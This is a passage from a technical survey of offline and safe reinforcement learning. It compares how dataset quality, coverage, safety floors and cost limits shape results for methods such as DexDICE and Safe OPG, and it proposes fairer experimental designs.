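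D4RL's labels do not cover safety. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds safety labels by setting a limit on the total torque a robot's joints could use and relabeling the existing logs accordingly. This makes it easy to test several limits on the same data, but none of the policies that produced the logs was trying to meet a limit.

### Measuring trajectory quality and coverage

Instead of relying on labels, Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured two properties of each log directly. Trajectory quality is the log's average return on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best policy found by ordinary online training. State-action coverage is

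coverage = unique state-action pairs in the log / unique pairs in a reference log

The reference log is the same size and comes from all stages of a policy's training, which usually includes a wide variety of behavior.

The researchers created 150 logs from six simple tasks, using random, expert, mixed and noisy-expert policies as well as complete training histories. They trained nine algorithms five times on each log, producing 6,750 policies. Imitation worked well when trajectory quality was high. Q-learning methods without a constraint needed high coverage. Methods that stay near the logging policy did well if either quality or coverage was high, or if both were moderate. The training histories combined fairly good behavior with wide coverage, which may explain why most algorithms did well on them.

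*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) supports part of this account. Unconstrained Q-learning was unreliable on narrow logs, even when they contained many high rewards. CQL, a pessimistic method, could learn from good trajectories regardless of coverage.

Which measure matters more also depends on the task. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which studies job scheduling, coverage mattered more than trajectory quality. The paper attributes this to scheduling having a reward at every step that matches the final objective and trajectories that are all the same length. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies large populations of interacting agents, also found coverage the better predictor, except with fully random or expert logs.

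Neither measure shows whether there is enough evidence about a particular choice. Coverage counts a pair with one visit the same as a pair with a thousand, so the delivery robot's three right turns would count as covered even though SPIBB rightly does not rely on them. Logs with similar scores can also lead to very different results. In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) varied the number of logging policies and their randomness. They found that measures of return and coverage overlapped heavily between the settings, while the algorithms' performance differed greatly.

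Schweighofer and colleagues' results are also limited because they tested each policy in the simulator at intervals during training and reported its best result. An engineer who has only a log could not identify that result without running the policy.

### Varying safety and performance separately

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) varied safety and performance separately. For each of six simulated robot tasks, they trained four kinds of policy, combining safe or unsafe behavior with high or medium reward. The medium-reward policies earned about half the reward of the corresponding near-optimal policies.

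Their method, also called DexDICE, needs no recorded rewards or costs. It learns from a small set of safe runs, which may earn little, and a small set of high-reward runs, which may be unsafe. A larger set of unlabeled runs provides evidence about how actions change the state. The method looks for a policy that solves

minimize D(d_π‖d_P) subject to supp(d_π) ⊆ supp(d_S)

Here d_π, d_P and d_S are the shares of time that the policy, the high-reward runs and the safe runs spend in each state-action pair, and supp is the set of pairs with a share above zero. The policy therefore imitates the high-reward runs as closely as it can while using only pairs that occur in the safe runs. A classifier estimates which pairs occur in the safe runs.

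Suppose 19 of the warehouse robot's 20 safe trips are slow in both aisles and the other is fast in the empty aisle. If its policy had to resemble the safe trips on average, the robot would usually drive slowly. The support constraint would let the robot drive fast in the empty aisle every time, because it did so on one safe trip. If it had never done so on a safe trip, it would have to drive slowly there too.

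Seo and colleagues used a set of safe runs and a set of high-reward runs, with 20 runs in each. They varied the share of runs that were both safe and high-reward from 5% to 95% in one set while keeping it at 50% in the other. This changed how well the runs in the safe set performed and how safe the runs in the high-reward set were. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit and kept its reward high at almost every setting, while the competing methods got much worse as data quality fell. It performed poorly when only 5% of the high-reward runs (one in 20) were safe.

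Another experiment varied the size of each labeled set from 2 to 20 runs while keeping the other at 10. DexDICE struggled only when it had two safe runs, which were too few to estimate reliably which actions were safe. But the method also had 2,000 unlabeled runs in every case, so this experiment shows that it needs few labeled demonstrations, not that it works with a small log.

With 10 runs in each set, DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 DSRL benchmark tasks and had the best reward among the safe methods on 19. A variant that matched the safe runs' overall distribution met the limit on 32 tasks but had lower average reward in all three task groups. The support constraint's main benefit was therefore higher reward, rather than meeting the limit on more tasks.

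One useful way to compare these logs is by the share of high-reward runs that are also safe. The share is 3% on PointCircle1, where a robot earns reward by circling, and 52% on CarRun, a driving task. On PointCircle1, imitating the high-reward runs gave a reward of 0.75 at more than four times the cost limit. DexDICE stayed within the limit but earned almost two thirds less reward. On CarRun, it earned almost as much as imitation. The share doesn't reliably predict the loss of reward by itself, though. It was also 52% on one of the traffic tasks, where DexDICE earned only a little over half as much reward as imitation.

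Seo and colleagues didn't measure novelty. The support constraint rules out new actions, apart from any that the trained network chooses by mistake.

### How a relative floor changes the comparison

A safety floor tied to the logging policy's value rises as the logs improve. For example, a MovieLens recommender that ignores the logs and picks familiar films at random has a value of 0.253 in all seven settings. With the worst logs, this is 1.27 times the logging policy's value, well above the 95% floor. With the best logs, it is only 0.88 times the logging policy's value, which is below the floor. The recommender would count as safe in four of the seven settings.

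Relative value also makes methods trained on poor logs look better than they are. Under "Safe OPG: one recommender policy above a statistical floor", the naive method has a relative value of 1.415 with the worst logs, and Safe OPG has one of 0.982 with the best logs, but both correspond to a true value of about 0.28.

A company deciding whether to replace its current policy needs the relative figure, but someone comparing methods across different logs also needs the absolute one. For example, Safe OPG's average policy had a value of 0.207 with the worst logs, so it would have failed there if the floor had been 0.24 in every setting.

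A relative floor becomes harder to meet as the logging policy improves. The cost limits in "Offline reinforcement learning with a cost limit" are fixed, so a safer logging policy makes them easier to meet.

### What violation counts can show

Safe OPG had no violations in 30 runs at each of the seven MovieLens settings. A setting with a true violation rate of 9.5% would still have a 5% chance of producing 30 clean runs ((1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence, the runs at each setting rule out only rates above about 9.5%. All 210 runs together rule out an average rate above about 1.4%, but one setting could still have a rate close to 9.5% if the other six had rates of zero.

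Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a violation, or 93 runs if one of them has a violation. The result applies only to new runs of the same simulation, since users of a real service could behave differently.

Small differences between methods are uncertain too. At one setting in "DEPSUE: allowing more new actions over several deployments", five deployments led to 3 violations in 30 runs and two deployments led to none. If the true rates were equal, all three violations would fall on the five-deployment side about 12% of the time. The naive method had violations in all 30 runs at two settings, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

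As with FOCAL, an average cost within the limit can hide violations. Seo and colleagues count a task as safe if the average cost over five training runs is within the limit. On PointButton1, a task in which a robot presses buttons, DexDICE's average cost was 0.95 times the limit with a standard error of 0.09, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. DexDICE also completed all 10 trials on a real robot without getting too close to an obstacle, but 10 trials rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

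### What an average novelty score can hide

An average novelty of 10% across 30 runs could mean that every run recommended 10% new items, or that 3 runs recommended only new items and the other 27 recommended none. A company that trains one policy gets the result of a single run, so it would want to know how many runs reached a useful level of novelty and how widely the rest varied.

Reporting novelty and safety separately can also be misleading. Suppose 15 of 30 runs recommend 20% new items and fall below the safety floor, while the other 15 recommend no new items and stay above it. Average novelty is 10% and half the runs are safe, but no safe run recommends new items. A study should therefore report the share of runs that are safe and recommend new items.

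Even within one policy, an average can hide an uneven distribution. A recommender with 10% novelty might show every user an occasional new item, or show a tenth of its users only new items.

### The seven cases side by side

The seven cases define safety and novelty so differently that few of their scores can be compared directly.

| Case | Meaning of safety | Meaning of novelty | Assumption about unseen actions | Regimes tested | Sharpest conflict |
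|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Value no more than a small slack below the old policy's | Distance from the old policy | Keep the old probability, which is zero for new actions | Log size and quality of the old policy | Strong old policy, small log |
| Safe OPG | Lower bound above 95% of the old policy's value | Share of new actions | Worth zero in the safety test | Seven temperatures | Good, nearly deterministic logs |
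| DEPSUE | Average over deployments above the floor | Share of new actions | Worth zero until a deployment tries them | Seven temperatures and three random shares | Good, nearly deterministic logs |
| PONA | No floor | Share of new actions, within set limits | Effects of features add up, except within a chosen group | Log size and share of new actions in the catalog | High required share of new actions |
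| Pretrial scores | Worst-case utility no lower than the existing rule's | Different scores for the same kinds of people | Effects change slowly or add up | One real log from a rule that never varied | Interacting risk factors, or a high cost of crime |
| Robot skills | Limited divergence from an expert | Differences among the learned policies | Excluded | Amount of expert data and type of log | Few expert runs on an unstable robot |
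| Cost limits | Total cost within a fixed limit | Departure from the old policy, including new combinations of logged behavior | Too costly in CPQ; other methods vary | Many tasks and several limits | Unsafe old policy |

Only Safe OPG and DEPSUE use the same novelty measure and nearly the same safety test. A 10% share of new films is hardly comparable to a 10% change in pretrial scores, because all the pretrial scores were already in use.

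A safety constraint that requires matching the old policy's value conflicts most with policy novelty when the logs are good, while one that sets a fixed cost limit does so when the logs are unsafe.

### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would change one property of the logs at a time. Suppose three films succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Always showing the middle film and picking among all three at random both have a value of 0.20, so comparing their logs separates the effect of randomness from that of quality, though coverage also changes. To isolate quality, one logging policy could show the best film 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, while another shows the worst film 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Their values are 0.27 and 0.13, but they are equally random and cover the same films. The number of records should stay fixed in both comparisons, and a separate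 test can vary it.

Each kind of log should have its own plot, with novelty on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical axis. Each training run would be a point, and a horizontal line would mark the floor. The violation rate and its confidence limit should appear beside the plot. Readers could then see whether the runs with many new actions were also the ones that fell below the floor.

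The plot should also include random mixing, the simple baseline from the Wiki10-31K experiment. Its value changes in a straight line as the share of new actions grows, so a learned policy is better than mixing only if it lies above that line.

Kiyohara and colleagues did not include this mixing baseline on MovieLens. With the best logs, mixing could have matched Safe OPG's average value of about 0.284 while recommending about 14% new films, whereas none of Safe OPG's runs reached 10%. But an engineer who didn't know the new films' value could have guaranteed safety only up to a 5% share of new films.

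With a cost limit, even a small share of random actions can be unsafe. The appointment clinic's old policy causes 2 complaints per 100 reminders, and the limit is 5. If every app notification might cause a complaint, the clinic could safely send only about 3% of its reminders as app notifications. Imitating only the safe trajectories is therefore another baseline worth including when there is a cost limit.

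Finally, researchers should choose each method's settings without looking at the test results, which is why Fu and colleagues set aside separate D4RL tasks for tuning. DexDICE was safe on 31 tasks with one setting fixed for the whole benchmark, and on 36 when Seo and colleagues picked the best setting for each task after seeing the results. The fairer figure is 31, because an engineer who has only a log can't see the results before choosing a setting.
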